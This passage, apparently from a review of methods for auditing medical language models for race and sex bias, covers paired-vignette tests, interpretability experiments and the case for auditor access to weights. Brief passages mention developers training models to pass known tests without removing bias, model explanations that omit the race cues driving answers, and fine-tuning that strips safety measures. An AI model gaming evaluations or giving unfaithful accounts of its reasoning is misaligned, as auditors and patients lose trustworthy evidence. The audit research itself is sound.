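| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 against women |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 against women |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 against women |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.5 against men |
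| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 1.8 against men |

The last column follows from the standard flip rate *f* and the ratio *r*:

$$\text{net shift} = f\cdot\frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

Gemini almost never changed its answer when the prompts were identical, so nearly all of its 11.7% was a response to the patient's identity. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers at least about as often on identical prompts as on different ones. Their flip rates therefore say almost nothing about bias. (The blind vignettes also lack the patient's age, which may make a model less consistent, so the comparison is rough.)

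The direction of the flips is more informative, because random flips should go against men and women equally often. When DeepSeek gave the two versions different levels, it undertriaged the woman more than twice as often as the man. Nemotron's flips went against men slightly more often. Young and Matthews call that asymmetry small, but because Nemotron flipped so often, its net shift is about as large as Gemini's shift against women. The ratios for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral could easily be due to chance.

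Young and Matthews cite a French study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions, in which a model gave patients a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the text described them as women. They consider their own effects much larger, but they are comparing ratios with a percentage. The net shifts, 1.7 per 100 for Gemini and 4.4 per 100 for DeepSeek, are not far from the French figure.

The bias against women was strongest in chest pain, where it is especially dangerous. DeepSeek undertriaged the woman in 91 pairs and the man in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.83 to 1. Young and Matthews had expected equally large differences in psychiatric complaints but did not find them. In Gemini, the bias grew with age, from a ratio of 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and older. Among real heart attack patients, however, younger women have had the largest excess in deaths compared with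 men of the same age. An auditor guided only by that pattern might have tested younger patients and missed Gemini's bias against older women.

These findings support the case for custom tests fairly well. Gemini and DeepSeek agreed with the nurses' levels more closely than the other three models did, so a hospital that chose a model by accuracy would have picked one of the two that showed bias against women. But none of the five was accurate enough to use alone. Gemini matched the nurse's level only 44% of the time, and it assigned level 1 to 1.6% of cases, while nurses assigned it to 16.8%.

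Young and Matthews also tried three ways to reduce the bias. Asking the models to reason step by step made all five less accurate. With this prompt, Gemini put 93% of patients at the most urgent level, and the other four models had flip rates of 47% to 64%. Telling the models to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing its accuracy. The same instruction barely changed DeepSeek's ratio, and the flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano roughly tripled or more, to 34% and 38%.

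Removing the patient's identity was bound to bring DeepSeek's ratio to 1.00, as it did, because identical prompts cannot produce a real difference between men and women. The useful result is how much the removal reduced each model's agreement with the nurses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Gemini fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, while DeepSeek fell from 0.54 to 0.45.

Finally, Young and Matthews tested which cue mattered. For DeepSeek, changing only the patient's stated sex and pronouns gave a ratio of 1.57, while changing only the name, to another of the same sex and race, gave 1.02, so the stated sex mattered more than the name. For Gemini, each change alone flipped 18% to 19% of answers, more than the 11.7% for both together. They suggest that a name matching the patient's sex makes the model steadier. A simpler explanation is that they ran Gemini's single-change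 tests through a different online service from the one that produced the original answers. They do not appear to have rerun the originals there, so some of the flips may come from the change of service.

The vignettes also leave out much of what a triage nurse sees, such as whether the patient can walk or is struggling to breathe. Young and Matthews say that they tested the assignment of levels from text, which is only part of triage.

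### Asking the model to invent patients

An auditor can also ask a model many times to write a typical case of some disease, then compare the demographics of the invented patients with those of real ones. Zack, Lehman and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in *Assessing the Potential of GPT-4 to Perpetuate Racial and Gender Biases in Health Care* (2024). For 12 of 18 conditions, the share of at least one racial group among the invented patients differed from published American figures by more than 20 percentage points.

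In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For each of the 18 conditions, the team ran ten versions of the request 100 times each, which gave 36,000 cases from the two models.

The newer models did no better on race. The gap exceeded 20 points for at least one racial group in 14 conditions with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1. The median excess of Black patients was 44 points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The models invented too many Black patients for conditions including sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. Both models also tended to exaggerate the share of whichever sex was more common among real patients.

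Part of the problem may come from asking for one typical patient at a time. If 60% of the people with a disease are women, a model may choose a woman every time, and the auditor will then find a 40-point excess of women, although no single case is unreasonable. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fits this explanation. In a sample of 20 cases, the model described disease as "more prevalent in" some group but never used actual rates.

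This method suits a medical school that wants a model to write teaching cases, since students who read about sarcoidosis only in Black patients may be slow to recognize it in anyone else. A hospital cannot use it to learn whether the model would diagnose or treat a real patient differently. Docking and colleagues say that the link to clinical decisions still needs testing.

### Racial myths and clinicians' searches

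Some biases are factual errors, and an auditor can test for them by asking direct questions. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four commercial models about matters on which medicine once taught false racial differences. The models repeated debunked claims, according to *Same child, different risk*, a 2026 study of childhood obesity. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes a 2023 paper, apparently Omiye and Lester's, as finding such claims in every model.

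The nine questions are easy to send, and a clinician can check the answers against current guidelines. Med-PaLM 2 later repeated the skin-thickness myth on the same questions. But all these models are now several generations old, and a developer can easily train a model to answer nine well-known questions correctly. A model could also reject the old kidney formula when asked about it and still apply a race adjustment while drafting a note. An auditor concerned with kidney care should therefore also ask the model to estimate kidney function for a particular patient, with and without a stated race.

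Clinicians can look for less familiar problems by trying to make the model fail. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a workshop in which each team included at least one physician and one person with a technical background. The organizers asked the teams to write prompts like those they would use at work, such as requests to summarize a note or calculate a risk score, and not to add hostile commands that would never come up in real care. Failures in the workshop are therefore more likely to occur in a hospital than failures on deliberately provocative questions.

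A search like this produces examples of bad answers but doesn't show how often they occur. Ten bad answers could come from a model that fails often or from a team that searched for a long time. Finding none is also weak evidence of fairness, because the teams only try what they think of. The examples are most useful for building tests. If a physician notices that the model plays down one patient's pain, the auditor can turn that case into a few hundred paired tests and measure how often it happens.

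### Generated test cases

Writing hundreds of cases by hand is slow, so Fayyaz and colleagues automated it. Their program finds research papers that discuss both a given condition and some form of bias. It gives the full text of each paper to GPT-4, which writes yes-or-no questions about a patient and copies the passage each question is based on. Automatic checks then discard questions that the paper does not support.

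The program also looks up the condition in a large medical vocabulary to check which groups it can affect. The entries related to pregnancy mention "female" many times and never "male", so the program makes no male versions of pregnancy questions. For conditions that affect everyone, it inserts each sex or ethnic group at the same place in the question.

The program produced 243 vignettes from ten papers on obesity. Fayyaz and colleagues showed 22 adults with postgraduate degrees some of these alongside other vignettes, without saying which was which, and asked which looked more likely to reveal bias. The raters preferred the program's vignettes to a selection from EquityMedQA in 57% of comparisons, and EquityMedQA's in 23%. Nobody checked whether the vignettes they preferred actually revealed more bias.

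The team then tested five models with public weights. They conclude that the two medical models did worse than the three general ones, but their figures mostly show the opposite. The largest racial gaps were in Mistral and Gemma, both general models, and the medical model BioMistral had gaps of three percentage points or less.

People also need to review the questions. One sample question is whether an insurer is justified in charging a patient more solely because of obesity. A model's answer to this policy question reveals little about how it would treat someone. Fayyaz and colleagues describe their program as a screening tool that will raise some false alarms, and they want clinicians and patients to review what it finds. With that review, the program could save an auditor most of the work of writing questions.

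### Probabilities and embeddings

Some providers let customers see the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. An auditor can then detect a shift too small to change the answer. In the made-up chest-pain case, where the chance of staying in the hospital was 90% for the white man and 70% for the Black man, these probabilities would show the gap immediately.

Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, used this approach on notes from 1,001 intensive care patients. They changed one detail at a time, such as the patient's ethnicity or heart rate, and had eight models predict whether the patient would die and how long they would stay. They compared the probabilities of the possible answers before and after each change. They also calculated the perplexity of each note, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually appear:

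$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P(t_n)\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the note and *P(tₙ)* is the probability the model assigns to each token. A rise in perplexity after a change means the model assigns lower probabilities, on average, to the note's tokens when it describes the new patient.

Changing a patient's gender or ethnicity had small average effects but altered up to 23% of predictions. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for white and Asian patients. But the models were poor at the task, choosing the right length of stay on the original notes 26% to 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four equally common categories. Such bias is a reason to worry about the model in general, but hospitals shouldn't use predictions this inaccurate, whether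 or not they are biased.

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues could do little of this with a closed model. They could compare answer probabilities for GPT-4.1 mini, but had to leave it out of the perplexity analysis because they could not get the probability of every token in a note.

Embeddings are even harder to use. *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* (Gray and Wu, 2025) presents a test, developed at the US Food and Drug Administration, that measures whether a model places disease names closer to words for one group than to words for another. The test draws small sets of group words at random 100 times, calculates a bias score for each draw, and uses the spread of the scores as its measure. This lets it compare several ethnic groups at once, whereas older tests could compare only two.

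The study found significant associations in BioBERT, a model trained on medical abstracts. Some of these are desirable, since a medical model should connect ovarian cancer with women. All six models tested are old and have public weights. A vendor that sells embeddings usually makes them with a separate model, so an auditor who tested them would learn little about the chat model that doctors use.

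### Cost and comparison

The usual objections to custom tests are that nobody can compare vendors with them and that they cost too much. The cost is real but often exaggerated. A program like the one by Fayyaz and colleagues can draft the cases, and an auditor can reuse suitable items from public datasets. The bias test in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, which adapts its questions as the model answers, used 304 items that physicians selected from a public dataset and 111 that three clinicians wrote. Most hospitals could build a test of that size.

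Getting permission to use real cases may be harder than getting the cases. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement before they can use MIMIC-IV. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini in a private environment to comply with the dataset's terms. A hospital has its own records, but before sending them to a vendor, it must remove identifying details or arrange similar protection. Invented cases avoid this problem but are less realistic.

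A test written for one task isn't tied to one model, so it can still be used to compare vendors. A hospital can write its test once and send it to every bidder. Young and Matthews compared five vendors this way, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) covers six families of models in a single audit. A custom test can also become a shared one. The design of the *Nature Medicine* audit was later reused by the same group to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

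Tests built for one task make results harder to compare between hospitals. If one hospital reports a flip rate of 6% on dizziness cases and another reports 12% on chest pain, nobody can tell from those rates which model is fairer. Hospitals that share a task could share a test, but a group that wants to rank every model on the market needs a common dataset.

Supporters of public datasets also worry that auditors who write their own test can adjust it until it gives the result they want. Young and Matthews dealt with this by registering their main hypotheses and thresholds before they tested any model. After seeing results from two models, they changed the criterion for judging whether a fix had worked, and they say so in the paper. A hospital could do much the same by writing down its cases, its measure and the largest difference it will accept before testing any vendor's model.

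## The case for access to weights and training data

A paired test can show that a model rates women's chest pain as less urgent than men's, but not why. The cause might be the training text, the ratings used to tune the model, or an instruction the vendor added. Until someone finds the cause, a hospital has little reason to trust a fix or to assume that the bias won't appear in untested tasks. Some researchers therefore think auditors need access to the model's weights and training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this view.

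Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible prompts to test. An auditor who sends a few thousand vignettes can prove that a model is biased on some of them, but not that it is fair on every other prompt. The result also depends on which vignettes the auditor thought to try. A developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without removing the underlying bias. An auditor who sees only the final reply can't tell whether the model itself is fair or a separate filter is catching its worst answers. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their decisions.

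Much of the paper is about finding rare inputs that break a model's safeguards. This matters less for bias, since a nonsense string that no doctor would type poses little threat to a patient's care. The paper's points about causes are more relevant to bias.

### What each level of access adds

Casper and colleagues call query access "black-box" access. "Grey-box" access adds some information about the model's workings, such as the probability of each token. "White-box" access lets auditors inspect the weights and activations and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. For a bias audit, these levels differ mainly in which questions auditors can answer.

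| Access | What the auditor can do | Question about bias |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send vignettes and compare the replies | Do the answers differ between groups? |
| Token probabilities | See how likely each possible answer was | Is there a difference too small to change the answer? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Does a little retraining remove a bias, or bring back one that the developer had removed? |
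| Weights and activations | Read and alter the model's internal calculations | Does the model register the patient's race or sex, and does this change its answer? |
| Training data and records | Read the training text, the instructions to raters and the internal test results | Where did the difference come from, and did the developer know about it? |

Even without special permission, auditors can sometimes do more than query a closed model. Some vendors show customers the model's output probabilities or let them fine-tune it. Benkirane and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini this way, without seeing its weights. Fine-tuning could also test whether a developer's fix for bias lasts. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety measures, and a fix for bias might be just as easy to undo. An auditor could check by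 fine-tuning the model on ordinary clinical notes and repeating the paired tests.

The developer's records may be the most underrated item in the table. If the developer already knows that its model underestimates one group's pain, an auditor with access to the internal results can start with that problem. Outsiders can't know, for instance, whether OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for bias beyond the one evaluation in its card.

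### A biased algorithm that never saw race

The best-known medical example of what inside access can reveal is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), which predates today's chatbots. It examined software that American health systems use to choose patients for programs that give people with complex needs extra nursing time and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan had access that outside researchers rarely get: the scores from one widely used algorithm, its input data, the quantity its developer had trained it to predict, and the patients' later medical records.

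Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, the average Black patient had 4.8 chronic conditions and the average white patient had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. When the researchers simulated a version in which equally sick patients were equally likely to qualify, the Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

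The developer had trained the algorithm to predict next year's medical costs, reasonably assuming that patients with higher costs are sicker. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it underestimated how sick Black patients were.

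The researchers tested for bias by checking whether patients with the same score had the same outcome on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, W] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, B]$$

Here *R* is the algorithm's score, *W* and *B* stand for white and Black patients, and *Y* is the outcome. The two sides were close when *Y* was cost but far apart when *Y* was illness. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who compared the algorithm's predictions only with the costs it was built to predict would have called it fair.

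A paired test would have missed the bias. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, so changing a patient's race could not have changed the score.

To confirm the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the same hospital's data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer then confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

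Doctors had not solved the problem by reviewing the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the program, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients by score alone. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

This is strong evidence for inside access, but not for access to weights. The researchers needed the patients' records and the target, not the weights. Any hospital already has its own records and could have found the gap by comparing the scores with its patients' diagnoses. Knowing the target explained the gap and showed how to fix it. Detecting a biased target may also require little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for doing so and tests it on the same cost example with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

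Tuning a language model can go wrong in a similar way, even though the model has no single medical target like cost. Developers reward the answers that raters prefer, using those preferences as a proxy for good medical advice. If the raters rarely notice when an answer overlooks a disabled patient's needs, tuning will do little to teach the model to consider them. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about unrepresentative raters, whose views can suggest which biases to look for. Only the developer's records would show who the raters were and what instructions they received.

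### The same model trained on different text

Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, examined how the choice of training text affects bias. They assembled HC4, 89 billion tokens of English-language health writing. Nearly all of it is research papers and abstracts, and clinical guidelines make up well under 0.1%. They then trained nine small models from scratch, three each with the designs of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. For each design, they trained one model on HC4 and the other two on equally large collections of general web text. The training text was therefore the likely reason for any difference in behavior between models of the same design.

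The researchers tested the models on exam cases involving pain. They made versions of each case that stated the patient's ethnicity, sex or age, and a neutral version that left it out. Then they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the names of various drugs, and summed up the results for each group in a net score:

$$\text{NBPS} = M_{\text{over}} - M_{\text{under}}$$

*M*<sub>over</sub> is the number of drugs that were significantly more likely for that group than in the neutral version, and *M*<sub>under</sub> is the number that were significantly less likely. The score counts drugs without measuring the size of each difference, so many tiny differences could produce a high score.

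The direction of the bias depended on the training text. For Black patients, the models trained on HC4 tended to prescribe more pain drugs than in the neutral version, while the models trained on web text tended to prescribe fewer. The pattern reversed for elderly patients, with the HC4 models less likely to prescribe opioids and the web-trained models more likely to prescribe pain relief.

Maslenkova and colleagues also gave the models a general bias test, which measures the tone of sentences they write about people of different ethnicities and sexes. The HC4 models were more neutral on this test, but they had the strongest tendency to overprescribe to particular ethnic groups, especially Native American and Middle Eastern patients. A developer who chose training data based on the general test would have been falsely reassured about bias in pain relief.

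The study doesn't trace any of these differences to particular documents, for example by searching HC4 for papers about opioids and Native Americans and checking whether models trained without them behaved differently. Training text can't be the whole explanation, because models of different designs learned different biases from the same text. The models were also tiny, with 124 to 179 million parameters, and Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of the sensitivity to patients' backgrounds to fade in larger models.

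An outside auditor couldn't repeat this experiment on a leading closed model, since training even one new copy would cost too much. Reading the training data would be more realistic but still difficult, because there is so much of it. GPT-6 Astra's training text, for example, is over a hundred times the size of HC4. An auditor would need a specific suspicion to guide the search, which would probably come from a behavioral test.

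### Race and sex inside the model

While a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. With the weights, a researcher can read these numbers, change some of them and see what happens to the answer. Changing them is important because the activations may encode that a patient is a woman even if this doesn't affect the answer, so finding her sex there doesn't show bias.

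In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) edited the activations of OLMo-7B-Instruct, a model with public weights, to change the gender of the patients it invented. When they asked the unedited model to describe a typical patient with multiple sclerosis, it invented a woman 94% of the time. They then copied the model's activations for the last word of "The patient is Male" and repeated the request, inserting the copied activations where the model processed the name of the disease. When they at least doubled the copied values, every invented patient was a man, and the quality of the writing hardly changed.

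To find out where the model keeps a patient's sex, they repeated the swap at different layers and words and calculated a rewrite score each time:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_*(\text{Male}) - p(\text{Male})}{1 - p(\text{Male})}$$

Here *p*(Male) and *p*<sub>\*</sub>(Male) are the probabilities that the model will write "Male" before and after the swap. The score is 0 if the swap doesn't change this probability and 1 if it makes "Male" certain. High scores clustered in a middle layer, at the end of the disease's name. Activations copied from the words "prostate cancer" also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers, which suggests that the model stores maleness in much the same form whatever the topic.

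Information about race appeared in both early and middle layers, and changing a single layer had less effect than it did for sex.

Ahsan and colleagues then used the method to look for bias. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the comparison by sex, they first removed words like "she" from the summaries. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with female activations than with male ones, and 8.25 points more often with Black activations than with white ones.

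They also ran an ordinary paired test, stating the patient's sex or race in the prompt, and found differences of 3.6 points for sex and 4.3 points for race. For sex, the paired test gave the same answer as the internal method with far less work. For race, the internal method found a larger difference, but it varied by about 5.8 points either way across four wordings of the question, so it is weak evidence that paired tests miss anything.

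Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. In two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2, they looked for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary described a Black or a white patient. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The best feature in each model responded to "African American" and to conditions more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

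Next, they amplified this feature while the models read 500 accounts of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying the equivalent feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. The models also explained their answers, but none of the explanations mentioned race, so a doctor who relied on them would not have known that race was involved.

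These numbers don't measure how much worse the models would treat a real Black patient. Ahsan and Wallace chose how strongly to amplify the feature partly by how many yes answers resulted. Because the feature also responds to cocaine and gunshot wounds, amplifying it probably changed more than the patient's race. The experiment is good evidence that the models associate Black patients with violence, but it provides little evidence of how often this association affects an ordinary answer.

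Switching off the feature reduced bias in a simple task. Of the cocaine users the smaller model invented, 88% were Black without intervention, 64% when the prompt warned against stereotypes, and 46% with the feature off. But in more realistic tasks, such as finding evidence for a diagnosis in a patient's notes, switching off all the race features the researchers had found changed the models' preference for yes or no by less than 3%. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race, which anyone with query access can write, did better. It significantly narrowed the racial gap in four of five tasks, but overcorrected in the fifth.

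Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, had similar trouble with versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They used sentences from clinical notes that either stated a patient's race or only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. The two kinds of cue were linked to different ideas inside the models. Direct mentions of Black patients were associated with words like "African", and indirect ones with Haiti and the Caribbean. An auditor who tests only stated race could therefore miss how a model responds to indirect cues. The researchers also reversed the effect of the neurons most closely tied to race. This changed some biased predictions, but much of the bias remained.

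Gemma's activations revealed a good deal about race even though nearly all of the notes left it out. This counts against one of the more attractive ideas in the paper by Casper and colleagues, who suggest that if nobody could detect a user's politics in a model's activations, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't flatter users politically than any number of good replies. The medical equivalent would be a model whose activations reveal nothing about race, and few useful medical models are likely to meet that standard.

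The research is also at an early stage. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of work on medical models as underexplored. Its main experiments used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and nobody outside the company that owns a closed model can run the same experiments on it.

### Why auditors with the weights still run paired tests

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a more moderate position than Casper and colleagues. They think auditors should always have query access and sometimes more, but often don't need full access to the whole development process. One of their reasons is that a vendor can hardly deny what its system outputs, such as a recommendation to send a Black patient home but keep an otherwise identical white patient. If an auditor finds a suspicious feature or a lopsided training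 set, the vendor can argue that it never affects a patient. The same behavioral test also works on any model, even one the vendor has completely rebuilt.

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much access it needs. The auditor starts from a presumption, for instance that the vendor complies with the law, and whoever disputes it has to provide the evidence. The threshold for rejecting the presumption determines how often a fair model would fail by mistake. Once a regulator has set these terms, statisticians can work out what evidence the test requires, and the auditor can ask for inside access if queries can't supply it. A vendor would find that request harder to refuse than a general request to see everything. But this approach wouldn't have helped much with the cost-based algorithm unless someone had already thought to test for illness as well as cost.

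Having the weights doesn't remove the need for behavioral tests. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured bias in ten models only by comparing their answers, although the researchers had the weights of all ten. A customer of a closed model could run the same test. The researchers had the models assign urgency levels to 352 real cases of children in an emergency department, then added one line about the child's background, such as ethnicity, insurance or housing, and checked whether the level changed. The prompt included an instruction to ignore such information.

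Access to the weights did make the test easier to repeat. Aljohani and colleagues first ran each model five times on the same cases, and seven of the ten gave identical answers every time, so their noise floor was zero. Another model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 3.72% of the cases, so the team dropped it from the bias analysis. Anyone can download the same weights and check these results. Most audits instead use a vendor's online service, so their results apply to a model with no fixed version, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* points out.

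The researchers could also try to fix the problem by retraining one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 117,000 generated cases paired with urgency levels that nurses had assigned. Across all the added lines, the share of changed answers fell from 16.02% to 5.27%. The retrained model raised the urgency in every case when the added line said that the child was having a seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore additions. Two much larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and the medical model MedGemma-27B-IT, changed their answers about 41% of the time, so neither size nor medical training guaranteed stable answers.

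These percentages overstate the bias, because each comes from comparing a case with an extra line to one without. Before retraining, Qwen changed its answer in 15.9% of cases when the line described the child as white and 19.0% when it described the child as Black, so most of the effect evidently came from adding any line at all. Some differences between groups also remained after retraining. The retrained model lowered the urgency in 7.7% of cases when the child had commercial insurance and 4.0% when the child had none. Few people would have predicted the higher rate for commercially insured children, and inspecting the weights alone would not have revealed it.

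### Who can demand access

Companies object that inside access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already handle this problem. Financial auditors work under strict confidentiality rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. An AI company could let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, or run their analyses on its own servers and return the results without letting anyone copy the weights. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make such remote access both flexible and secure. For medical bias, a secure room where auditors could read the instructions to raters and the internal test results would be a good start, and it wouldn't expose the weights.

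Few auditors can insist on access to weights or training data. The European Commission has the strongest legal power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can request access to a general-purpose model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, either to check whether a developer is complying with the Act or to investigate Europe-wide risks. Hospitals have no such right, even if they suspect that their triage software is biased.

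In the United States, Section 1557 requires hospitals to look for discrimination but doesn't entitle them to a vendor's weights or training data. The Office for Civil Rights can ask a hospital for evidence, but the hospital can't provide information the vendor never gave it. The source attributes that ONC is abolishing were the closest thing American hospitals had to a right to this information.

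Outside assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements with the companies. Whether any of them examines medical bias depends on what those agreements cover, and hospitals have no say in the terms. A hospital usually has its best chance of getting answers before it signs a contract, when it can ask the vendor what the model was rewarded for in training, which patient groups the vendor tested it on, and what the tests found.

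## The case for evidence from patients and real use

Some researchers think that audits should measure what happens to patients, or at least what people do with a model's advice, because a changed answer does not show that any patient got worse care. If a model gives a man with chest pain a more urgent triage level than a woman with the same symptoms, the auditor still has to find out which level was right. And if the nurse overruled the model, the difference may have affected nobody.

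This approach suits hospitals better than it suits other auditors, because hospitals have their patients' records and can track what their staff do with each recommendation. So far there is little evidence of this kind. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage published from 2010 to 2025. In four of them, AI models predicted well which adults would deteriorate or need critical care. But the review's findings on equity were projections that depended on assumptions, and nobody had observed them in patients.

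### Pairs of patients who looked equally ill

Jarrett and colleagues built patients' outcomes into a paired test in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers used emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. They paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, where only one of the two later deteriorated. They then asked three open-source language models to predict which patient was more likely to get worse and to say who should go first. When the records contained only neutral clinical facts, all three models chose the sicker patient at a rate well above chance.

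Next, the researchers added one detail to the summary of the patient who later got worse, and asked the model again. Suppose two patients arrive with stomach pain and the same triage level, and one is in intensive care the next day. At first the model puts that patient ahead. If it reverses the order after reading that this patient often visits the emergency department, the added detail has made it put the sicker patient second.

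*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study that ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused harmful changes in up to 9.5%, and stigmatizing wording caused more harm than neutral wording. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* summarizes the same study and also lists homelessness, substance use and age as harmful details. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

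The 9.4% and 9.5% are the highest rates the team found, so the typical rate was lower. Some of the changes could also be noise, since a model with almost no preference between two patients will sometimes switch at random. But noise can't easily explain why the frequent-visitor label did harm in every model. Neither can the extra text, since adding the patient's race or insurance also lengthened the summary and did no consistent harm.

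The result for race may be consistent with the *Nature Medicine* audit, even though all nine models in that audit changed their recommendations for patients labeled as Black. Many of the changes in that audit were toward more care, while Jarrett and colleagues looked for patients who lost priority. A model could order extra tests for Black patients without lowering their priority.

A bigger difficulty is that some of the added details are medically relevant. An 80-year-old and a 30-year-old with the same vital signs don't face the same risk, so a model should reconsider when the age changes. The recorded outcome is the original patient's, and may no longer be the right answer for the patient in the altered summary. Frequent visits could also indicate, on average, a less serious problem. A model that relied on this might be right about most frequent visitors and still miss the few who are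 about to collapse, who are the patients triage is meant to find.

No patient's care depended on the models in this study. The models also compared only two patients at a time, while a triage nurse has to rank a whole waiting room. The results varied a lot between models, so a hospital can't use them to predict how the closed model it wants to buy would behave. But the hospital can run the same test itself, because the method requires only old records and query access. Alexander reports that the researchers advise hospitals to check any triage model against past patients' outcomes before it influences care, and to test how details such as a psychiatric history affect its output.

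### Doctors and the public using a model

Even a fair model can contribute to unequal care if doctors follow its advice for some patients and ignore it for others. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) looked for this among 50 American physicians in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. Each physician watched a video of a patient who had felt unusually tired and short of breath after a walk. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw a white man, and the rest saw a Black woman reading the same script. The physicians looked at an ECG and answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment. After each answer, they got help from GPT-4 and could change the answer.

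Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, a gain of about 18 percentage points in both groups. Much of the improvement came on the first question. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12% of the physicians initially gave it. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week.

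Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 improved the physicians' decisions without adding bias. That is plausible for this one case, but the trial could detect only some kinds of bias. On the first two questions, every physician read the same prepared answer from GPT-4, so the advice could not differ between the two patients. These questions tested whether physicians accept the same advice equally for both patients. The researchers did query GPT-4 separately with and without the patient's race and sex, and its suggestions stayed the same.

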